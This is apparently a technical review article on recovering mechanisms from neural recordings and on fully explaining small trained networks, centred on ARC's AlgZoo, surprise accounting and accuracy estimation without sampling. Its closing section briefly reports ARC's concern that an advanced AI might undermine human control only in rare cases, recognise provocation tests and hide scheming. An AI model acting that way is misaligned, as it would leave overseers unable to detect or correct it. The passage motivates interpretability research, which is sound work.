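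They recorded 5% of the neurons in each network and fitted a linear model with five hidden variables to each set of recordings. Both models reproduced the recordings very well, and both were approximate line attractors. An established score for line attractors is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two longest time constants, and a value above 1 counts as a positive result. Both models scored above 6, so the slowest pattern lasted more than 64 times as long as the next slowest.

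Two neurons are enough to show the effect. Let neuron 2 excite neuron 1 with weight w, with no other connections, and let both receive independent noise of equal strength:

τ dz₁/dt = −z₁ + w z₂ + noise, τ dz₂/dt = −z₂ + noise.

Fitting a one-neuron model to a long recording of neuron 1 alone gives a neuron that excites itself with weight w²/(2 + w²). For w = 4 this weight is 0.89, which gives a time constant of 9τ. The true neuron has no connection to itself and a time constant of τ. Its activity changes slowly because its unrecorded input does, and the one-neuron model can reproduce this only through self-excitation.

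The same happens with longer chains. A chain of D neurons can hold a signal for roughly Dτ, so a model with few variables can imitate a long chain only by using a large eigenvalue. Qian and colleagues proved that as the chain grows while the number of recorded neurons stays fixed, the fitted model's leading eigenvalue approaches 1 and the others approach 0, as in a line attractor.

Fitting can be equally misleading when the recorded network is low-rank. *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained RNNs*, a shorter version of the work, reports that models fitted to recordings of 5% of the neurons in certain rank-two networks had a false line attractor, and that models fitted to recordings from rank-three networks had a false plane of slow states. With nonlinear units, the fitted models could also have stable fixed points and limit cycles that the original network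 lacked.

Fits mainly mistake chains for line attractors, rather than the reverse. If the connection matrix is symmetric, the fitted time constants never exceed the longest true one, and a good approximate line attractor remains visible even at 5%. A fitted line attractor is therefore expected whether the real system is a line attractor or a chain. This matters because several studies have used such fits to argue that line attractors in animal brains accumulate rewards or internal drives. The usual preference for the model with the fewest hidden variables makes the problem worse.

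Recording more neurons reduces the error in the inferred dynamics only slowly. In a simple model of a bistable circuit, *Latent computing by biological neural networks* calculates that the error in an inferred growth rate is proportional to the circuit's timescale and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of recorded neurons. A memory that lasts ten times as long therefore requires 100 times as many neurons for the same accuracy, as long as the recorded neurons are a small fraction of the total. The study concludes that predicting activity over seconds may require recordings from millions of neurons.

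Some reconstructions succeed. *JEDI*, which generates a separate set of low-rank weights for each condition, recovered the arrangement of fixed points, including an approximate ring, in a simulated network trained on a memory task. In a test with inputs of different frequencies, the low-rank model's eigenvalues followed the input frequency, while those of an unrestricted model did not.

### Correct hidden states with incorrect dynamics

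A model might be expected to have the right mechanism if its internal variables match the hidden variables of the system. Zang, Hao and Cai (2026), in *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, tested this on the equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 for the electrical impulses of a squid's nerve fibre. The equations contain the measurable voltage V and three hidden variables, n, m and h, which control the flow of ions. Each follows a rule of the form

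dm/dt = (m<sub>∞</sub>(V) − m)/τ<sub>m</sub>(V),

so it moves towards a target value at a speed that depends on the voltage.

Zang and colleagues simulated 2,600 trajectories. In some they controlled the current and measured the voltage, and in others they did the reverse. The models received 15 milliseconds of both signals and had to predict the next 20 milliseconds of the measured signal. They never received the hidden variables n, m or h. After training, the researchers fitted a map from each model's internal state and the voltage to these variables, and used it to check both their values and their rates of change.

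With three internal variables, the prediction error became almost identical across training runs, and the map recovered the hidden variables with an average R² of 0.995 on familiar kinds of experiment. (An R² of 1 is perfect, and a negative R² is worse than always guessing the average.) On unfamiliar kinds, the average R² fell to 0.38, though models with six internal variables reached 0.84. The rates of change were much less accurate. The following results are for m when the experimenter imposed the voltage, and they exclude times near sudden voltage changes.

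| Internal variables | R² for m from the voltage alone | R² for m from voltage and internal state | R² for the rate of change of m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.976 | 0.992 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.976 | 0.994 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.976 | 0.994 | 0.11 |

The voltage alone almost determines m, so the high scores for its value are weak evidence about the model. Small errors in the value of a fast variable can also cause large errors in its rate of change. An error of 0.01 in m changes the rate given by the true equation by 0.01/τ<sub>m</sub>. With a time constant of 0.1 milliseconds, that is 0.1 per millisecond, compared with 0.002 for a variable whose time constant is 5 milliseconds. The model's own rule adds another error, which may cancel or reinforce the first. Two models with equally accurate values of m can therefore have very different errors in the dynamics of m.

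The true equations passed the test when Zang and colleagues rewrote them in other coordinates. The R² for the rate of m was 0.995 after a linear change of coordinates and 0.970 after a nonlinear one. Other designs showed the same gap as the trained models between the value of m and its rate. The best predictor, a linear recurrent design called S4D, scored 0.993 for the value and 0.41 for the rate.

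### Good predictions with the wrong connections

In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) used a simulated zebrafish larva whose circuit they knew completely. The fish has a body, moves through simulated water and responds to moving stripes. They recorded all 36 units in the part of the circuit that turns visual motion into swimming commands, collecting 400,000 samples in total under four patterns of motion. They used three patterns for training and test data and held out the fourth to see whether the models would generalise.

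A language model wrote and revised programs that compute the next state from the current one and the sensory input. A search procedure kept the programs that predicted best on validation data. The best program had almost ten times less error than standard forecasting methods over 256 steps, but it did much worse on the fourth pattern of motion.

The program's connections were also wrong, as Lueckmann and colleagues found by comparing its Jacobian with that of the true circuit. In the true circuit, units in a late visual area receive input from an earlier area and do not excite or inhibit one another. The program made little use of input from the earlier area and relied on connections within the late one, so it replaced sensory processing with memory.

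They repeated the search with information about which connections exist, but not how strong they are or whether they excite or inhibit. The best program from this search recovered the connections' signs and relative strengths. Its error in the connections was over 30 times smaller than the unconstrained program's, and its error in the response to a sudden disturbance was over five times smaller. It also generalised much better to the fourth pattern.

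Ranking models by how well they predict from past activity alone can lead a researcher to reject the correct mechanism. In a control experiment, Lueckmann and colleagues gave the true circuit its past activity but no sensory input, and it predicted worse than a naive rule that assumes constant activity. Without input, the circuit's activity dies away, while in the recordings the stripes kept it going.

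### Stimulation, wiring data and identifiability theorems

Stimulation can distinguish mechanisms that look the same in passive recordings. In the two-neuron example with w = 4, if a brief pulse raises the activity of neuron 1 alone, 14% of the disturbance remains on average after 2τ, whereas the fitted model predicts 80%. Qian and colleagues likewise recommend directly perturbing the activity as the main test of a proposed attractor.

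Training data can also include responses to stimulation. *Perturbational Validity for Foundation Models of Brain Dynamics* (2026) used simulated systems with two stable states to train one model on passive recordings and another on recordings with varied inputs. For a new system, the passive model predicted nearly the same vector field with and without an input pulse. The other model captured the effect of the pulse and recovered both stable states and the barrier between them. The simulation was small, and both models received 20 exact values of the new system's vector field, which no experiment on a brain could supply.

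Wiring diagrams are becoming available for larger parts of animal brains, but Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, point out that these diagrams do not determine the physiological properties of individual neurons. The zebrafish test was also easier than a real one would be, because the search received hints about the circuit's layers and the role of each input as well as its wiring, and the recordings covered every unit.

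An identifiability theorem states when data can determine a mechanism at all. Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, consider hidden variables x with the update

x(t+1) = m(t) ⊙ g(x(t)) + B u(t) + noise.

The function g is the unknown dynamics, u is the stimulation, and B determines which variables the stimulation reaches. ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The list m(t) contains 0 for each variable under stimulation and 1 for the rest, so a variable under stimulation does not depend on its own past.

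They prove that even without stimulation, unlimited data determine the hidden variables up to an invertible linear change of coordinates and a shift. Such a change preserves the number and stability of fixed points. With stimulation, the data determine each variable separately, except for its order in the list, scale and zero point. This requires that for every pair of variables, some stimulation pattern reaches exactly one of the two.

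The theorem's other assumptions explain why the earlier failures don't contradict it. Different hidden states must always produce different noise-free measurements, but recordings from 5% of a chain cannot distinguish all its states. The noise must be Gaussian and able to carry the system to any state, whereas the system may stay in one basin throughout a real recording. Stimulation also helps here, because it can push the system into regions it would not otherwise visit. The theorem also assumes that stimulation completely overrides a variable, but a current injected into brain tissue usually adds to the existing activity.

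The model must also be flexible enough to represent the true system. Tolle and colleagues simulated three theories of decision-making, one with a single stable state, one with a line attractor and one with two stable states, and trained models on 40 stimulated trials of each. Nonlinear models recovered all three vector fields, but linear models merged the two stable states of the third system into one. They also applied the method to recordings from macaques and humans, where the true dynamics are unknown, so they could test only whether the models predicted responses to new stimulation. In a first demonstration on the human data, the models predicted responses to stimulation at a site left out of training.

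## How completely a trained network can be explained (from 2024)

Unlike neuroscientists, people who study an artificial network know every weight, can record every unit without noise and can run the network on any input. But it is still unclear how much of the network's behaviour they can explain, or how they would know that an explanation is complete. The usual checks, the share of activity explained and the effect of silencing units, do not settle this.

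The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation that looks for ways to check whether AI systems are safe, has proposed a stricter standard. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. ARC has spent longest on the recurrent networks that read a list of numbers and report the position of the second-largest. Their update is

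h(t+1) = max(W h(t) + v x(t), 0),

where x(t) is the next number in the list, v holds the input weights, and the state starts at zero. There are no biases. After the last number, a matrix of output weights turns the state into one score for each position, and the highest score is the answer. The test lists consist of independent Gaussian numbers with a mean of zero.

| Units | Length of list | Parameters | Accuracy | Explained by ARC | Best hand-built network |
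|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | Fully | 100% |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | "More-or-less" fully | 99.99% |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Partly | 99%, with 22 units |

### Estimating accuracy without running the network

For ARC, explaining why a network is accurate means estimating its accuracy from the weights instead of from trial runs. This is called a mechanistic estimate. A very crude one for the largest network is 10%, since there are ten positions to choose from. A better explanation should give a more accurate estimate.

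One way to judge such an estimate is to compare it with sampling, which runs the network on random lists and counts the correct answers. Sampling is hard to beat because 10,000 runs give the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points and take a fraction of a second on an ordinary computer. Each run of the 16-unit network takes about 2,900 multiplications, so 10,000 runs take about 29 million. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) introduced the conjecture that some mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation, provided it receives suitable advice about the network.

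An estimate of a single network's accuracy can be right by luck or copied from the table (95.3%). ARC therefore suggests adding enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy noticeably, and averaging the estimate's squared error over many networks altered this way.

The other test, surprise accounting, measures how much of a network's behaviour still looks like coincidence. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* defines the total surprise, in bits, as the surprise of the explanation itself plus the surprise that remains once the explanation is known. The first term counts how often something in the network happened to fit.

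ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight inputs and always outputs TRUE. Without an explanation, the circuit gives the same answer on all 256 possible inputs for no apparent reason. Specifying that the last gate is an OR takes one bit, because it could have been an AND. But an OR gate outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs, so each TRUE then carries only 0.415 bits.

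| What the explanation includes | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates in the two halves | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also that every AND in one half is an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With all the patterns included, one half of the circuit is the negation of the other, and a statement or its negation is always true. ARC built the circuit from a random half and its negation, so there was no further structure to find. In general, ARC counts an explanation as full when its total surprise, in bits, is no greater than the bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. A table of memorised answers can therefore be a full explanation if the network contains nothing simpler.

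Neither test requires a proof. In Anselmi's adders, every unit's activity stays within narrow bounds, so a proof is short. In a larger network, a proof has to allow for the worst possible combination of many small interactions, even those that have nothing to do with the task. ARC points to work on a small transformer trained to find the largest number in a list, where the shorter the proof was, the less accuracy it guaranteed. What ARC calls a heuristic explanation instead treats anything unanalysed as random. Mathematicians reason this way when they expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, which nobody has proved. The heuristic estimate of the transformer's accuracy was much closer to the true value than the proofs' guarantees were, but it may have to be revised if someone finds more structure.

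### The network with ten parameters

A network with two units can find the smaller of two numbers, which in a list of two is also the second-largest. ARC's hand-built version has the update

h₁(t+1) = max(−h₁ + h₂ + x, 0),
h₂(t+1) = max(h₁ − h₂ − x, 0),

and its scores are h₁ − h₂ for the first position and h₂ − h₁ for the second.

| List | State after the first number | Second state before thresholding | State after the second number | Scores | Answer |
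|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | (1, 0) | (2, −2) | (2, 0) | (2, −2) | First position |
| (3, 1) | (3, 0) | (−2, 2) | (0, 2) | (−2, 2) | Second position |

Both answers are correct, since each gives the position of the 1. In general, the final state contains x₂ − x₁ in unit 1 if that difference is positive, and x₁ − x₂ in unit 2 otherwise. So the network is right for every pair of unequal numbers, including negative ones.

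The trained network has the same pattern of signs with less tidy weights. In threshold networks, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights to match changes nothing, with a unit's connection to itself staying the same. ARC used this freedom to set the input weights to +1 and −1. The recurrent weights then have the form

| | From unit 1 | From unit 2 |
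|---|---|---|
| To unit 1 | −a | b |
| To unit 2 | c | −d |

where a and d lie between 0 and 1, and b and c are at least 1.

Suppose the first number is positive. The state is then (x₁, 0), and the second number makes it

(max(x₂ − a x₁, 0), max(c x₁ − x₂, 0)).

The network correctly outputs the first position when x₂ is above c x₁, where only unit 1 is active, and the second when x₂ is below a x₁, where only unit 2 is active. Both units are active only when the numbers are fairly close, with x₂ between a x₁ and c x₁. In that wedge, the difference between the scores has the form p x₁ − q x₂, so the answer is reliable only if p and q are almost equal. There is a similar wedge for negative numbers, and ARC found that p and q agree to within about one part in 2,048 in both wedges.

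The network therefore makes mistakes only when the two numbers differ by less than about 0.05%. Pairs of independent Gaussian numbers are equally likely to point in any direction of the plane, so the error rate is the share of directions in which the network is wrong. That share is about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. A handful of operations on the weights gives an estimate that would otherwise take tens of thousands of sample runs, since a test on 5,000 random pairs would have a two-thirds chance of finding no error.

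ARC then added up the surprise:

| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| Signs of the ten parameters | 10 |
| Whether each recurrent weight is larger than 1 in magnitude | 4 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of the four regions outside the wedges | 4 |
| Near-equality of the coefficients in the two wedges, at 11 bits each | 22 |

The total is 40 bits, and almost no surprise remains because the calculation is practically exact. ARC considers this a full explanation because training probably did have to make the coefficients in the wedges nearly equal. But nobody measured how much optimisation went into the network, so this conclusion is partly a judgement. If each of the ten parameters takes 32 bits, the upper limit on that optimisation is 320 bits.

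The explanation can also be used to repair the network. Setting a, b, c and d to 1 and the output weights to +1 and −1 closes both wedges and gives the perfect hand-built network.

ARC checked the ten-parameter network region by region. With four units and three numbers, there are already too many regions for checking each one to be a good explanation. ARC used approximate symmetries among the weights to reduce the number of checks, and produced two estimates of the accuracy that require different amounts of computation. The estimates roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. It is less clear whether they amount to a full explanation, but they did show how to build a network of this kind that is right 99.99% of the time.

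### A running maximum inside the largest network

In the network with 16 units and ten numbers, each unit can be on or off at each step, which allows up to 2<sup>160</sup> combinations. Most of them never occur, but there are still too many to check one by one. ARC instead looked for small groups of units that receive almost no input from the rest of the network.

Units 2 and 4 form such a group. Their weights are approximately 0, +1 or −1 after rescaling, and if p is the activity of unit 2 and q that of unit 4, the update is

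p(t+1) = max(p + q, 0),
q(t+1) = max(x − p − q, 0).

Neither activity can be negative, so p(t+1) is simply p + q. Writing M for the sum p + q gives

M(t+1) = M + max(x − M, 0) = max(M, x).

Each new number replaces M if it is larger. Since M starts at zero, it is always the largest number so far, or zero if all of them have been negative. Unit 2 holds the previous maximum, and unit 4 holds how much the latest number raised it.

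Three more units make use of this maximum. Unit 7 receives p + q − x, so its activity is the amount by which the largest number so far exceeds the latest one. Unit 6 receives only p − x. At that moment p is still one step behind, so unit 6 makes the same comparison but leaves out the second most recent number. Unit 1 combines signals from the other four units and leaves out the third most recent number. The list 2, 7, 3, 5 produces these activities:

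| Latest number | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Their sum | Unit 7 (all numbers) | Unit 6 (without the second most recent) | Unit 1 (without the third most recent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In the last row, adding the latest number, 5, to the activities of units 7, 6 and 1 gives maxima of 7, 7 and 5. Leaving out the 3 makes no difference, but leaving out the third most recent number lowers the maximum to 5, so that number must be the largest and 5 the second-largest. A network that had such a maximum for every position would have the information it needs.

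ARC built such a network by hand. It has 22 units, computes all ten of these maxima and is right 99% of the time, making less than a quarter as many mistakes as the trained network. This shows that the method works, but not that the trained network uses it throughout. The trained network has only 16 units, and ARC could not match most of them to units of the hand-built one. Most of the 11 units outside the group have many strong connections. Even within the group, the weights are only approximately whole numbers, with errors that grow as the calculation gets longer. Like the programs that MIPS extracts from networks, the hand-built network shows one way to do the task.

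The five units allow some predictions. For example, if every number in the list is negative, units 2 and 4 should stay close to zero and provide no information. Such lists are therefore a good place to look for mistakes, though they make up only about one in a thousand test lists. But nobody can calculate the 95.3% figure from the five units, so ARC regards its explanation as incomplete. It has challenged others to estimate this network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does, and says it would consider success a major breakthrough.

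### Two partial answers

One reader, in a reply to *AlgZoo*, studied units 1, 6, 7 and 8. The recurrent input to each is close to a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. This formula accounts for 99.2% of the variance, though only about 95% in some subsets of the data. The reader understood only part of how the network's weights produce this behaviour and had not worked out how the network tracks the second-largest number's position.

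Martin Keane looked at the whole network and found that disabling almost any unit badly reduced its accuracy. Keane instead simplified the inputs, setting all the numbers except the two largest to zero. The network was always right on these lists. Its state moved along a spiral with each step, so its final angle showed how long ago a number had appeared. The output weights converted this angle into a position. A smaller shift in the state, about a quarter of the size, distinguished the position of the second-largest number from that of the largest.

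This mechanism is plausible, but it applies to a case where the network makes no mistakes. The errors on ordinary lists, 4.7% of the total, must come from the other eight numbers, so an accuracy estimate has to include their effect.

When another participant asked for such an estimate, Keane worked out which units are active at each step after a large input. With this pattern fixed, a single matrix describes all the remaining steps. The magnitude of its largest eigenvalue is between 0.76 and 1.05 if the largest number comes before the second-largest, and between 1.37 and 2.91 if it comes after, depending on the positions, so the network handles the two orders differently. The calculation predicts the final state for any two numbers in known positions. Keane was unsure whether this was what ARC had wanted, and the calculation did not include an accuracy figure.

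Nobody appears to have published a solution since. When ARC announced a contest on a related problem later in 2026, it still described efficient estimation as challenging for even tiny trained networks.

### Easier when the weights are random

The contest was about feedforward networks with random weights, which ARC hopes to understand before it returns to trained networks. Random weights contain no learned structure, so treating everything as random should work well.

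Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (May 2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, showed that a wide random network's average output can be estimated with less computation than sampling needs. Their method calculates how each layer changes the distribution of the inputs, without running the network on any examples. For a single threshold-linear unit (ReLU) with a standard Gaussian input, a formula gives the average output exactly, 1/√(2π) or about 0.399, whereas an estimate from 10,000 samples is typically off by about 0.006. The distributions in later layers are no longer exactly Gaussian, so the method also tracks cumulants, numbers that describe the mean, the covariance and departures from the Gaussian shape.

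For networks 256 units wide with two hidden layers, the best versions were around 1,000 times as efficient as sampling. With four layers, they were 10 to 100 times as efficient, and with eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues also estimated the probability of rare outputs. Using as much computation as 5,695 samples require, their method had a typical error under 30% for events 100 times rarer than sampling could reliably detect.

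The 16-unit network is poorly suited to this method, even apart from its training. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error shrinks at least as fast as (L/n)<sup>K</sup>, where L is the number of hidden layers, n is the width and K is the highest order of cumulant used. For four layers of 256 units, L/n is 1/64. A recurrent network that reads ten numbers resembles ten layers of 16 units, for which L/n is 10/16, so adding higher-order cumulants hardly reduces the error.

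Depth also hurt analytic methods in the contest, whose first phase used random networks with 32 layers of 256 units. In *Predicting a network without running*, the entrant jamesrahenry reports that carefully chosen samples beat purely analytic methods. One team replaced every approximation in the standard analytic method with the true value and found that even this perfect version would have placed only about fifth. In jamesrahenry's comparison, the depth at which sampling overtakes the analytic method rose from about 24 layers at a width of 64 to more than 48 at a width of 1,024.

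### A network that plans

Researchers have learned a lot about much larger recurrent networks by asking narrower questions. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, studies a network of 1.28 million parameters that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box or push two at once, so a careless move can make a level impossible to solve. The network learned by trial and error, with rewards for placing boxes and finishing levels and a small penalty for every step.

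Despite this penalty, the trained agent sometimes walks in circles before it touches a box, usually near the start of a level. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that this gave it time to compute. When they showed the network the starting position several times before letting it move, it solved more levels.

The plan is visible in the network's state. The state consists of channels, each with one value for every square of the board. Some channels represent a path, with one group for each direction of movement. High activity on a square in a "down" channel means the agent plans to move itself or a box down from there. Other channels represent only the near future and predict the next few actions very well.

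The recurrent weights build this plan step by step:

- Some weights extend a path from square to square in a straight line, and then add turns near walls or where it meets a path in another direction.
- Channels for different directions inhibit one another, so only one direction wins on each square. When the researchers removed these connections, the network could no longer choose between plans.
- If a path runs into a wall, negative activity spreads back along it and erases it. Without this negative activity, the agent ignored the wall.

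An observer can therefore read the agent's intended route before it moves and predict what will go wrong when a particular set of connections is missing. ARC's test doesn't require such predictions about individual decisions. But the description does not give the share of levels that the agent will solve. It also identifies only "sort of" a value function, the part that judges which plan is better, although the project aims to tell reliably what goal a network pursues. Hannagan's account of the Continuous Thought Machine is similarly incomplete, since it describes how the state follows a moving fixed point but not how the network recognises an image.

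Explanations of recurrent language models are more limited still. In 2024, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose reported in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* that most of the methods they tested, which were developed for transformers, also work on Mamba and on RWKV, another recurrent design. One method steers what a model writes by recording its activity on pairs of contrasting texts and later adding the average difference to its activity. Another shows, at each layer, what the model would predict if it stopped there. The same year, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau found that Mamba recalls facts through particular components in its middle layers, much as transformers do, and that editing the weights there could insert new facts. These methods can change a model's output or locate a piece of information, but they leave most of the computation unexplained.

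### Whether small networks have to come first

ARC argues that researchers have put too much effort into understanding small parts of enormous models and too little into completely understanding slightly complicated ones. A large language model can easily find the second-largest number in a list, so a full understanding of the model would include how it does this. Currently, nobody fully understands even a 432-parameter network that does only this task. ARC concludes that fully explaining its small networks is practically a prerequisite for fully explaining language models.

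The argument is sound, but it applies only to people who want a full explanation. The Sokoban network has about 3,000 times as many parameters as ARC's hardest example, yet researchers still found its plans and interfered with them. Someone who wants to steer a model or correct a fact in it can judge an explanation by whether the change works.

The number of parameters is also a poor guide to how hard a network is to understand. ARC's hand-built network has more units than the trained one but is far easier to understand, because each unit has a single function. The trained network has to do the whole task with 16 units, and Keane found that it needs nearly all of them. A larger network might have room to keep its functions separate, so the smallest networks may not be the easiest to start with. But a larger network won't necessarily keep them separate, and the planning agent is only one example.

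Partial explanations are weakest for rare behaviour, because its cause may lie in the part of the network that nobody has analysed. ARC worries that an advanced AI system might undermine human control only in unusual situations, and might recognise a test designed to provoke that behaviour. Running the system on many inputs would then reveal little, so ARC wants to estimate the probability of bad behaviour from the weights.

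A good estimate of average accuracy would not be enough for this. Behaviour that occurs on one input in a million changes the average by at most 0.0001 percentage points, so an explanation could omit it and still match the average almost perfectly. A discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises a related doubt. An explanation would have to cover a model's hidden scheming, even if the scheming contributes nothing to performance, without also spending effort on every other detail that is irrelevant to performance. It is hard to see what would direct the search for an explanation to the right details.

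ARC proposes to estimate the probability of the rare event directly, and to build the explanation during training so that it can account for how the structure arises. So far, the estimates of rare events work only for random networks. When Wu and colleagues used their method to train a small network to imitate another, the method was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the weights became less random as the network learned. They expect a method for trained networks will probably need a record of the training, so their conjecture does not cover cases where only the finished weights are available.
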